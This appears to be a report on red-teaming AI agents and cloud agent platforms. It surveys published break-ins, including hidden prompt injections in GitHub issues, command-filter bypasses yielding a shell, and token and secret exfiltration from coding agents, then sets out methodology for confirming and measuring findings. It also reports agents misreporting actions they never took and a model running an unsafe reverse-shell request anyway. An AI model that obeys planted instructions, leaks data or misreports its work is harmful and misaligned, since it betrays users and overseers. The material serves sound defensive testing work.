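Permission to edit an agent can be as powerful as permission to use its identity. In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July that researchers had made a rogue agent on Google's AI platform with a single edit permission, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. The article's tags suggest the platform was Dialogflow CX, Google's product for building chatbots, so the report shouldn't count as further evidence about Vertex AI. On any platform, testers should check what someone could do by editing an agent's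 tools or code, since the edited agent would keep its permissions.

All these companies sell cloud security products or services, which gives them a reason to make the risks sound large. Unit 42, for example, calls the toolkit's default permissions "Agent God Mode". Still, the providers' documentation or later fixes support most of the companies' main technical claims.

### A Kubernetes design that expects a hijacked agent

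Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design is for agents that manage systems on Kubernetes, much like the retailer's assistant that restarts services. It has seven layers: identity, authorization, isolated execution, network, tool calls, data and secrets, and detection. Rules about human approval and spending apply to all of them.

The agent can't change the cluster directly. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks the tool and its arguments against a policy. A tool server then submits the change to Kubernetes, which checks it again before accepting it. Scripts the model writes run in a sandbox with no credentials or outbound connections. In the retailer's case, the log server would have to fetch the entries and pass them to the script, which could analyse them but couldn't open the backups.

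Podala Narasimha gives the example of an attacker who writes a log line telling the agent to shut down the checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. He counts three independent barriers:

- A separate agent reads the log and passes on a quoted summary.
- The gateway refuses to reduce the copies to zero.
- Kubernetes refuses too, if the gateway has failed.

The summary is a barrier only if the planning agent treats it as data rather than as an instruction. If the attacker controls the agent, as he assumes, only the other two are barriers.

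The sample policies also seem to leave gaps. The Kubernetes rule applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster, but in his design the tool servers make the changes, and they run in a different section. As written, the rule wouldn't stop a tool server from shutting down the checkout. He states elsewhere that the rules should cover tool servers, so this is probably a slip in the example. The sample network policy limits which addresses an agent can connect to but lets it look up any domain name. Unless the cluster's name server blocks outside lookups, an agent could send data out through them, as BeyondTrust and Unit 42 demonstrated on AgentCore.

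Podala Narasimha describes the policies as illustrations, and a team would adapt them before use. He also proposes a test that would probably expose both gaps. The tester switches off every layer above a given control and checks whether that control stops the attack on its own. He leaves this test for future work and reports no attack success rates or red-team exercise.

What needs testing depends partly on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google and Microsoft offer managed sandboxes for Kubernetes, while AWS customers have to install and update their own. AWS's built-in network rules also can't filter by domain name, so its customers need an extra tool. A retailer that moved the same agent from Google to AWS would have to test its isolation and network limits again.

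Even if every layer worked, a hijacked agent could do harm within its permissions. It could restart a healthy service or give an engineer a misleading diagnosis. It could also include private data in its requests to the model's provider, because the network has to allow those.

### Guidance from SANS and AWS

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, have written guidance with three AWS specialists for companies that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises their position with the quotation "The model is never the control." They also want an agent to have no more access than its user, as AWS advises for execution roles.

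Rittenhouse and Johnson consider denying tool calls by default the most important design principle. Under this principle, a policy program examines each call's target and possible consequences, and blocks every call that no rule permits. They also recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

Help Net Security overstates the protection that default denial gives an agent that runs scripts. It describes default denial as the part that still works when the others fail, but the policy program checks only the call that starts the script. Default denial alone might not stop the ticket attack, but following the advice about storage would.

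If an agent misbehaves, the guidance calls for four actions at once: revoke its credentials and sessions, block its outbound connections, disable its tools, and restrict its access to data while increasing logging. Some of this should happen automatically, since an agent can do a lot before an engineer responds. A tester can rehearse the shutdown and time it. The tester should also copy the role's temporary credentials beforehand and check whether they still work afterwards, because an attacker could have copied them too.

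The guidance also recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the rules that detect unusual behaviour. This helps reduce false alarms, but the riskiest agents are running during that month, so the limits on their permissions need to be in place from the start.

### Which controls researchers have tested

A control should still work after the model is hijacked if a separate program enforces it and the agent can't change that program's rules. Several controls meet both conditions, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

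| Control | What enforces it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow execution role | The cloud's permission system | BeyondTrust and Unit 42 showed the damage that broad roles allow, but didn't repeat their attacks with narrow ones |
| Limits on name lookups | A DNS firewall | Gebala compared results with and without it, in one account |
| Policy on a tool call's arguments | A gateway or checker | Mellafe Zuvic, and Shayoni and colleagues, found that such checks blocked harmful calls in simulations |
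| Second check on changes to a cluster | Kubernetes | Podala Narasimha proposes a test but reports no results |
| Separate virtual machine for each session | The cloud provider | The AgentCore attacks used the role and the network, and didn't involve breaking out of the machine |

The cloud's permission system is much older than AI agents, and there is little reason to doubt that it refuses requests outside a role. The greater danger is that the role allows more than its owner thinks. None of these publications reports an attack on a running agent with all the controls in place, or a test that removes those controls one at a time.

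The retailer could run a small version of that test on its copy. It would remove the role's access to the backups, leave the outbound network open, switch off the script check in the harness and run the tester's script. If the script still can't open the fake customer record, the role's permissions protect the backups even without the other layers.

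## What have penetration tests of real agent products found?

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products and, on both, got a command line inside the container that ran the agent's code. They succeeded even though companies that sell agents usually review their code more strictly before a release than open-source projects do. Most published security research on agents concerns open-source software, because anyone can read and run it.

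### A GitHub assistant

The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues". When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant copies the repository. One or more agents then read the issue and its comments, locate the faulty code and suggest a fix. If the developer has turned on editing and adds another tag, more agents write the new code. The assistant posts the result on GitHub, and a developer decides whether to accept it.

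The researchers considered two attackers, a contributor and an owner. The contributor can at most read the code and open issues, so this attacker has to hide instructions in an issue or comment and wait for an owner to tag it, perhaps in good faith. The owner can also change the code and tag issues, and might use those rights to break into the machines that run the assistant.

Both attackers had two classes of target:

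- **Repositories they can't write to.** The assistant might propose code with a security flaw, plant a weakness that takes effect only in other software that uses the code, or reveal private code.
- **The hosting platform.** The attacker might run code there, or steal keys and other secrets.

The team received the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and attacked a copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment. For the injections, they assumed an attacker who could see only what the assistant produced, such as its comments on GitHub. Eykholt and colleagues state that access to the code only saved them time. This is plausible, because the assistant posted detailed feedback even after a failed injection, and an attacker could practise on a repository of their own. But the team didn't measure how long the attack would have taken without the code.

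The most serious attack went like this:

1. A contributor hides instructions in an issue. GitHub's formatting language allows text that doesn't appear on the page, so the owner sees a harmless bug report while the assistant reads everything.
2. The owner tags the issue.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions and asks to run a command. A filter compares the command with a list of permitted ones, which the developers had drawn up from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests.
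4. The command passes, because two of the permitted utilities have little-known features that can start other programs. The developers had banned one such feature but missed a similar one in the same utility.
5. The command opens a connection from the container to the attacker's server, and the attacker can now type commands inside the container.
6. The container can reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

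Someone who could only report a bug in one project could therefore reach the code of other projects. The assistant ran on open-source models of the time. A newer model might ignore more of the hidden instructions, but the filter and the container would be just as weak.

An attacker could also influence the assistant's recommended fixes without breaking in. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code instead of reproducing the bug, and when the two conflicted, it often trusted the issue. The attacker could invent an error and tell the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match. The original repository stayed the same, but the assistant based its recommended fix on the altered copy. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often this worked or whether a developer would have accepted the fix.

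### A platform for building agents

The second product lets customers of an AI service build chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a public web address. The attacker here is a customer with an ordinary account.

Such a customer can simply build a malicious agent, so Eykholt and colleagues put that out of scope. A malicious agent is not evidence about the platform's own security, just as a fraudulent website is not evidence about the company that hosts it. They looked for ways an agent could reach parts of the platform that its builder had no right to use.

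Two of the tools, the Python interpreter and the tool builder, ran code on the platform's machines. When the testers asked the model to use the interpreter to connect to an outside server and give them a command line, it noted that this might be unsafe, then wrote and ran the code anyway. In the tool builder, customers wrote the code and could run it from a debugging page without involving the model, so a more cautious model would have made no difference there.

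The platform was supposed to run customers' code, so the fault lay in the container around it. The container didn't limit outbound connections, restricted few system calls, and let code inside reach sensitive resources on the host machine. The testers also found certificates, internal service addresses and system details that the developers should have removed.

Eykholt and colleagues observed that files from one container persisted in later ones, which could let one customer read another's data. They don't describe reading another customer's files. A tester could find out whether this is possible by saving a marker from one account and looking for it from another, as can be done on AgentCore.

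### What the developers had assumed

After the tests, the researchers asked the development teams which protections they had relied on.

| Protection | What the developers assumed | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | An owner who tags an issue accepts whatever the assistant does | The owner can't see the hidden instructions |
| Pattern matching | A list of permitted commands keeps out dangerous ones | Permitted commands can start forbidden ones |
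| Existing cloud monitoring | Systems that had protected ordinary applications would protect an agent | The attack came from a trusted internal service and raised no alarm |
| Customers' own safeguards | Customers would add protections before using their agents in production | The platform's own container was open during development |

The GitHub team held that owners who apply the tag are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." This treats a request to look at a bug as permission to run any command. The product had a better approval step, where a developer reviews the proposed code before accepting it. That review may protect the repository, but it doesn't protect the hosting platform, because the assistant has already run its commands by then.

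The developers could add the missed features to the filter, but they would have to know every feature of every permitted utility, including those in future versions. Eykholt and colleagues also report that a command on the permitted list skipped the check against the banned list, so an attacker could append a banned command to a permitted one. A better parser would fix that mistake. A filter can still reduce accidents, but testers should assume it has failed when they test the container.

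The monitoring checked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, but the agent acted from inside. This finding is less certain than the others because the researchers don't say whether the pre-production copy had the same monitoring as the live product.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs. Access should depend on the repository and the current task as well as the user's role, so that an agent working on one customer's bug can't open another customer's code. Neither product consistently logged the agent's reasoning and actions, which would have made an attack hard to reconstruct. The researchers reported the flaws to the people responsible but give no results from a second test, so they don't show how much each remedy would help.

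### OpenClaw in February 2026

To find out whether agents had become safer since those tests, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the code and design of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, as it stood in February 2026. They chose it because companies often copy or adapt popular open-source agents. The review shows which defences a widely used agent had by then, but not whether the two commercial products had improved.

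OpenClaw had several security measures. Users can specify which people, chat groups, tools and devices it may interact with. It can run tools in containers, and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, checks its add-on skills. The developers also listed formal verification (mathematical proof) for parts of the system, but the repository with the proofs had disappeared, so the researchers couldn't tell what had been proved.

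Permission rules apply at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), and the order of precedence between them is complex. A user can write a valid policy that allows more than they intended, and an automated audit may miss the mistake because finding it requires knowing what the user intended. Defaults also need checking, because published descriptions of them conflict. Eykholt and colleagues list a container for OpenClaw's browser, whereas Van hamme and colleagues describe the browser as running outside it.

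By default, the main session runs outside any sandbox with the user's privileges and can edit OpenClaw's code and settings, so an injection could in theory make the agent switch off its own defences. On a computer that grants administrator rights without a password, the agent could then change users' passwords and keep control of the machine. Eykholt and colleagues consider this intrinsic to letting an agent act as its user. That seems too pessimistic, because developers could keep the settings where the agent's account can't change them, although the agent would then be unable to update itself.

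Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes how testers used only the chat window of a consumer assistant to gain full control of its backend, remove the safety rules in its prompt and turn it into a tool for attacking other users. The testers attribute much of this to instructions that told the agent to act on its own and be resourceful. Outsiders can't check the account because the testers, who sell such tests, don't name the product.

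### Novee's tests of three coding agents

In 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents ran in automated workflows on the vendors' own GitHub repositories, where nobody approves each action. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he used the vendors' default configurations and, for Google, the security settings its documentation recommends for untrusted input. The results therefore can't be attributed to customer misconfiguration.

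The table combines that account with eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026).

| Agent | Weakness | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Three flaws in how the harness decided what was safe | Run code, read files, and steal keys and access tokens | Several rounds of patches |
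| Gemini CLI (Google) | The harness didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set | Steal a token that could allow changes to Gemini CLI's own code | A new trust model for automated workflows |
| Codex (OpenAI) | One stage of a workflow could alter an instruction file that a later stage trusted | Control the agent's instructions from then on | A fix before Novee published |

The Gemini flaw could have spread furthest, because organisations that install Gemini CLI would have received any altered code.

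Each of Anthropic's patches closed the flaw Meged had reported, and he doesn't consider them careless, but he used each one to work out where to look next. By the last round, he could extract secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing a file or leaving anything in a log. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that one flaw let an attacker encode stolen data in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Mynavi News reports that one of the Claude Code flaws was difficult to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service.

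Meged argues that the leaks came from combinations of decisions that were each reasonable on their own. For example, a harness approves a command because the command only reads a file, and it publishes command output by default so that developers can see what the agent did. If the file contains a password, the password ends up on a public page.

This explanation fits Claude Code best. Google's harness failed to apply a restriction the operator had configured, which is a mistake whatever happens afterwards. Mynavi News attributes the Codex flaw to an error in the conditions for marking files as read-only. In all three agents, a later part of the system relied on an earlier judgement that no longer held, but this does not mean that all three had passed every safety check.

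Meged recommends checking again at the moment of use. Lazer and colleagues' tests of redirected file links point to the same remedy. eSecurity Planet advises companies to separate the stages of workflows like the one on Codex, so that they don't share a writable workspace.

At the retailer, a tester should therefore check both what a script may open and where its output goes, including into ticket replies.

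### Mandiant's client work

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tested an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and automated builds. The testers told the assistant it was part of an authorized security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to that outside account.

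The assistant had permission to read the repositories, and the company had approved GitHub as a destination. But GitHub hosts everyone's code under the same domain, so a rule that allows the domain also allows an attacker's account. The company could instead restrict which accounts the assistant may send code to, and have the harness supply the tokens so that the assistant never uses one from a chat message.

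How serious this is depends on who could use the assistant. If the testers' own account could already read the repositories, the assistant only let them bypass the network rules. Otherwise, it was also a confused deputy, meaning it used its own permissions to give them access that their account lacked.

An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from March, describes tests the firm ran for clients in 2025. In one, a chatbot cleaned a malicious message before displaying it, but the application's log kept the original. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, it loaded the original text in an automated browser, which gave them access to other cloud resources. The retailer's assistant reads logs all day, so its tester should check what happens to text that another program has marked as harmless.

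In another test, the application let Mandiant's team edit a different user's profile by changing an ID number. They planted an instruction in the profile, and the agent emailed them private data every time that user logged in. Other chatbots were open to SQL injection because they passed an order number straight to a database. Both are old mistakes in web applications, and a tester with no knowledge of AI might have found them with an ordinary web test.

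Clients sometimes worried about threats that didn't apply to their systems. The leaders of one organisation asked their security team to prevent theft of the model and poisoning of its training data, but their application called an outside provider's model and stored neither the model nor the training data.

The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a real attack on a software company, in which a developer's AI assistant recommended a package that an attacker had poisoned. After someone accepted the recommendation, the attacker stole access tokens and spread a self-copying program through about 100 internal repositories. An approval prompt does little to prevent such an attack if the person approving the package can't tell that it is malicious.

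### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the attacker started with very little access, often only the ability to write an issue or a message, and relied on permissions that the agent's owners had deliberately given it. The security checks were too narrow because they covered details such as a command's name or a website's domain, while the harm depended on what the command started or whose account received the data.

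The agent-building platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an exception to this pattern. Customers could run their own code directly, in a container with too few restrictions. A retailer that focused on prompt injection would miss this kind of flaw.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found the same flaw in six coding assistants that could let a malicious repository take control of a developer's machine. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high severity and fixed it. Eykholt and colleagues describe many agent vulnerabilities as familiar weaknesses in a new setting.

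### Why the cases don't give a rate

Nearly every published test of an agent product ends in a break-in, but the share of products that are vulnerable could be much lower, because testers may publish selectively. Suppose a firm tests 40 products, finds serious flaws in 10 and publishes the four most interesting cases. Readers would see four tests and four break-ins, just as they would if the firm had found serious flaws in 38 of the 40.

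The choice of targets also affects the results. Mandiant's clients chose what it tested in 2025, and its March edition doesn't include the number of tests or how many found nothing. IBM's team tests products regularly, but its paper covers only two. Novee tested three of the best-known coding agents, which may have stronger defences than a small company's product but also attract more attention.

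Even a random choice wouldn't help much with so few cases. If a share *p* of all agent products had serious flaws, the chance of finding them in both of two randomly chosen products would be *p*². That chance is still 5% when

**p = √0.05 ≈ 0.22**

so two break-ins out of two would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as low as 22%. IBM's tests do refute the idea that a company's stricter reviews are enough to prevent such flaws. They can't show whether proprietary agents are safer than open-source ones on average.

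Counting flaws is no better. Meged found three in Claude Code and one in each of the other agents, but he went back to Claude Code after every patch, so the count partly reflects how much time he spent on it. Testers and vendors may also disagree about what to count. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, reports on a white paper in which Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group argues that it has often been unclear whether a coding agent's behaviour is intended or a vulnerability.

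A rate requires a defined group and a count of everyone in it. The security company Apiiro came closer to this when it studied a setting in Claude Code. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a request to run a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public repositories and sensitive secrets in 1,994 of them:

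**1,994 / 103,617 ≈ 1.9%**

The article also mentions 1,105 repositories with "exposed real secrets", which would make the share about 1.1%, but it doesn't explain why the two figures differ. Both rates apply only to people who had published the file, which Claude Code tries to keep out of repositories, so the share among all its users could be much lower.

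## How does a tester show that a finding is real, repeatable and serious?

A tester can aim to show that a weakness in one deployment is real, how often attacks on it succeed and how much harm they could do. A handful of published break-ins is too few to estimate what share of agent products are vulnerable.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent, although the software counted every run as an attack. An earlier evaluation had put one open model's attack success rate at 62.8%. After Shaw rebuilt the test, the same model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it.

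### From suspicion to confirmed finding

Suppose a tester sends the retailer's assistant a malicious ticket and then notices that something has opened a database backup. The ticket may have caused this, but so may another program that uses the same role. To find out, the tester can work through five steps:

1. Record the exact configuration and restore it before every run.
2. Write down what will count as success.
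3. Run harmless controls.
4. Repeat the attack and account for every run, including those that crash.
5. Confirm the effect in records that the agent can't write or edit.

For the first step, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists what a tester should record: model versions and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, the initial memory and environment, and a trace of each run. The same prompt can lead to different actions if the agent's memory or a tool's reply has changed.

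A test result can depend on details that look irrelevant, such as the order in which an agent sees its tools. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran the 400 attack cases of the benchmark Agent Security Bench twice on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They changed only the hash seed, a number that can affect the order in which a Python program lists things. The verdict changed in 59 cases because the tools appeared in a different order. When they sorted the tools alphabetically, 48.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.5% in reverse order. The benchmark's naming convention happened to put the attacker's tool first in the alphabetical list. A tester should therefore record the order of the tools too.

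The definition of success can matter even more. Shaw scored the same recorded runs twice. The success rate was 21.7% when he counted any use of the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when he also checked what the agent had asked the tool to do. The user's own task often required the same tool, so the first method counted ordinary work as a successful attack. At the retailer, "a script read from cloud storage" would also be a poor criterion, because scripts read logs from it all day.

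Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. In a model compromise, the attacker's text changes the model's response. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's plan or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable change or disclosure outside the agent, such as the fake customer record arriving at a server the tester controls. A report should state which level the attack reached.

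### Controls

The most obvious control is the same ticket without the malicious instruction. If the assistant still opens the backups, the retailer has a permissions problem, but the tester hasn't shown that the instruction caused the access. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack. Otherwise, an attack with five tries may look effective only because the control had fewer.

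The tester should also send the fake record out by hand to check that the monitoring detects it. Without this check, a broken monitor would make it look as if the agent never leaked the record, even if it had.

A third control removes the supposed cause. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) runs attack code against the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program, because code that "succeeds" on both hasn't demonstrated the flaw. The retailer's tester could remove the role's access to the backups and run the attack again. If the fake record still gets out, the explanation was wrong or there is another route.

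Testers' own tools can cause false findings. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes a program to look for bugs in software. That program crashes because of its own bug, but the agent attributes the crash to the software, and the benchmark records a discovery.

### Why the agent's word is not enough

An agent may claim to have done something it never did. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) counts such claims separately, for example when an agent reports transferring money but never called the payment tool. In the test of AutoGen and CrewAI, Grok 2 described a web page it had invented, which was a false finding of this kind.

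A tester can also miss a real finding, because an agent may do something harmful and leave it out of its reply. In Gray Swan's public competition, attackers had to get agents to do both, and they often succeeded.

For the ticket attack, the tester needs three pieces of evidence. The harness trace shows that the model read the ticket and then requested the script. The storage log shows that the role opened the backups at that moment. The tester's server shows that the fake record arrived. Each piece could have an innocent explanation by itself, but a unique marker in the fake record makes it hard to explain all three that way.

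### Repeated and failed runs

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* that benchmarks typically run each combination of task and attack once. To see whether one run is enough, they replayed AgentDojo tests up to the point where the agent first read the injection, then ran the rest of each test several times.

When the models answered without extended reasoning, two runs agreed in 90% to 99% of cases. When they reasoned at length first, agreement ranged from 65% to 94%, because part of the decision to obey depended on what each model happened to write in its reasoning. On three of the four task sets, a tester using the small model Qwen3-8B would need 3 to 11 runs per task for the majority result to be right 90% of the time.

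Testers should count crashed runs separately from failed attacks. In several of Bounite and Iklassov's tests, the model's server rejected every request, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. In a less extreme case, attacks succeeded in 120 of 400 runs and 71 runs produced no usable result. The success rate is 30.0% if the tester counts those 71 as failed attacks and 36.5% if the tester leaves them out. It would have been 47.8% if all 71 had run properly and the attacks had succeeded.

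*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) also labels a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning, as when the retailer's assistant never opens the malicious ticket.

### Confidence intervals

If 8 of 160 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The Clopper-Pearson method, which works even when successes are rare, gives an interval of about 2.2% to 9.6% here.

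Its upper limit is the rate at which a result this low or lower would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. With no successes in *n* independent attempts, the calculation is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so for 160 attempts

**(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025**

**p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 0.023**

The upper limit is about 2.3%. That may sound safe, but if it were the true rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

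**1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90**

or about 90%. The true rate could also be zero. The test simply can't distinguish a safe system from one that would probably fail against a persistent attacker.

Smaller tests rule out much less. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), most results for leading models come from five contests per combination of attacker, defender and scenario. If five independent attempts all failed, the upper limit on the attack's success rate would still be about 52%, so the paper rightly warns against treating zero successes as a guarantee.

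Comparisons need large samples too. Shaw calculates that a tester would need 62 attack scenarios per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%. With only 43, a working defence could easily appear to make no difference.

### Why repeating one attack is not enough

The calculation above assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester sends the same ticket 160 times, the result shows how reliably that ticket fails, but little about the other tickets an attacker could write.

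Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero in the LogJack tests came from 32 attacks repeated five times each, for a total of 160 runs. If all five runs of an attack always had the same outcome, there would be only 32 independent results, and the upper limit of the confidence interval would rise from 2.3% to about 11%. The correct limit probably lies between the two. Even the higher limit applies only to attacks similar to the 32 tested, because a confidence interval can't account for new attacks that the tester didn't think of.

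In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment and found that its 10,200 rows of results covered 180 different requests, based on only 15 tasks. Their models always gave the same output for the same input, so the repeats confirmed that the software was consistent but added no evidence about other tasks.

*MemForm (2026)*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, accounts for the relatedness of questions in the same case by resampling whole cases. It repeatedly draws a random set of cases, each with all its questions, and recalculates the success rate. The spread of those rates gives the confidence interval.

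*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) reports both how many vulnerabilities an attacker exploits at least once and how often individual attempts succeed. Suppose the retailer's tester sends ten different tickets ten times each, and ten of the 100 attempts succeed. If all ten successes come from one ticket, the cause may be an unusual phrase, but if each ticket succeeds once, the assistant's weakness is much more general and blocking one phrase won't help.

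### Automated judges

A large test may produce thousands of traces, so testers often use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. They check the model's decisions against human labels for a sample of the traces.

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) compared a judge with two security professionals on 91 records. They agreed on 94.5%, and the judge never confused a success with a failure. This is encouraging, but if the records are independent, the true rate of such confusion could still be as high as about 4%.

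The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited two judges on samples containing equal numbers of attacks labelled as successes and failures. People agreed with one judge 94% of the time and with the other 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. Because labelled successes made up only half of each sample, about 12% of the first judge's successes were false, and about 4% of the second's.

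False successes distort low rates the most. If *r* is the true attack success rate, *s* is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures it mistakes for successes, then

**reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f**

Suppose the judge is right 98% of the time in both cases, so *s* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.02. If half of all attacks succeed, the errors cancel and the reported rate is 50%. But if only 1% succeed, the judge reports almost 3%:

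**0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.030**

A tester who has measured *s* and *f* can estimate the true rate from the observed rate, but the estimate will be poor when real successes are rare. For a rare and serious outcome, it is safer for a person to check every supposed success against the logs.

Judges' decisions can also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov had seven models allow or block 98 proposed actions, presenting the same evidence in different orders. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions. The most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed on 7%. These models were judging whether an action should go ahead, not whether an attack had worked, but a tester can check either kind of judge by shuffling the evidence and seeing whether its answers change.

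Ordinary grading code can also give wrong verdicts. In Ahmed and Abbas's original experiment, the grader could record a successful attack only in runs labelled as malicious, so the same behaviour in a clean run would have passed as harmless. This made attacks seem to succeed only when the tool descriptions contained malicious text. After they removed the label from the grader's inputs, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be ordinary completed tasks. Three transfers of protected data and one unauthorized forwarding were real. Other testers can check for this mistake by changing only the label on a recorded run and confirming that the verdict stays the same.

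*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends saving the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success. It also separates the judge that guides an attacker's search from the one that scores the final result. This is sensible because a search guided by one judge may find text that exploits that judge's errors without compromising the agent.

### How often researchers take these steps

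Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that attacked agents and released some of their materials. Sixteen tested single agents, and seven tested a defence. Only one entry in the review's list of targets names commercial assistants (Bing Chat and Copilot). Most of the others are benchmarks, research agents or frameworks for building agents. Some are fairly realistic, such as MCPTox, which uses tools from 45 live MCP servers, but they are not a company's own deployment with its own permissions.

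The review's table has no column for repeated runs, so it can't show how common they are. Baek and colleagues warn that published code doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the results. Because they selected only studies with public materials, their sample probably makes the field look easier to check than it is.

Other surveys find similar gaps. Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of 86 papers used attack success as their main result, but only 19 of those 66 also reported how well the agent did its normal job under the same attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that 32 reported information about the model and 26 gave an exact link to their materials. Nobody can rerun the original test without knowing the model's version.

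### Scoring severity

A confirmed finding may still be trivial. Security teams usually rate the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score out of 10. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the CVSS base metrics describe the flaw itself, while optional metrics cover factors that change over time and the needs of a particular organisation. The scorer picks a category for each metric, and a formula converts the categories into numbers.

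The ticket attack doesn't fit these categories well. Suppose a tester using CVSS 3.1 decides that an outsider can attack over the network without an account, read highly confidential data and change nothing, with no effect beyond the system that has the flaw. The tester still has to decide whether the attack counts as complex, given that it usually fails, and whether it requires action by another user, given that an engineer has to ask the assistant a question first.

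| Attack complexity | Another user must act | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 7.5 | High |
| Low | Yes | 6.5 | Medium |
| High | No | 5.9 | Medium |
| High | Yes | 5.3 | Medium |

Each choice is defensible, because the attack may fail 95% of the time but sending another ticket takes little effort. The base score doesn't include the success rate or the number of tries an attacker gets, so the report should give both alongside it.

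CVSS also works best for a single flaw, but the ticket attack combines three: a model that follows strangers' instructions, an unchecked script and a role with too much read access. Scoring each separately could make all three look moderate. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) places CVSS metrics on an attack tree and rates the harm at the attacker's final goal. When a step can be prepared in several ways, it uses the complexity rating that most of them share. This could understate the risk when one route is easy and two are hard, so Van hamme and colleagues' rule of using the easiest route seems better here.

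Other proposals grade what the agent did. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) argues in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* that a yes-or-no score leaves out what defenders most need to know, which is how harmful the resulting action was. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* similarly points out that such a score treats a loss of ¥50 and one of ¥40,000 alike. For the retailer, the severity of the attack depends mostly on what is in the backups, so a tester cannot score it properly from the model's behaviour alone.

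### Disclosure and disputed findings

When a flaw is in somebody else's product, a tester normally reports it privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. An attack on an agent may involve several vendors. The retailer can correct its own role, but only the supplier of an MCP server can correct that server's code, and only the model's provider can retrain the model. The tester should send each of them the part they can act on, along with the configuration, the controls and the number of attempts, because a single screenshot of a bad answer is easy to dismiss as chance.

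A vendor may accept that the behaviour occurs but deny that it is a defect, as AWS did when it called its sandbox's behaviour expected. Three questions help to settle such a dispute:

- Did the vendor's documentation promise something different when the customer chose the product?
- Does the problem occur with the default settings?
- Can the customer prevent it?

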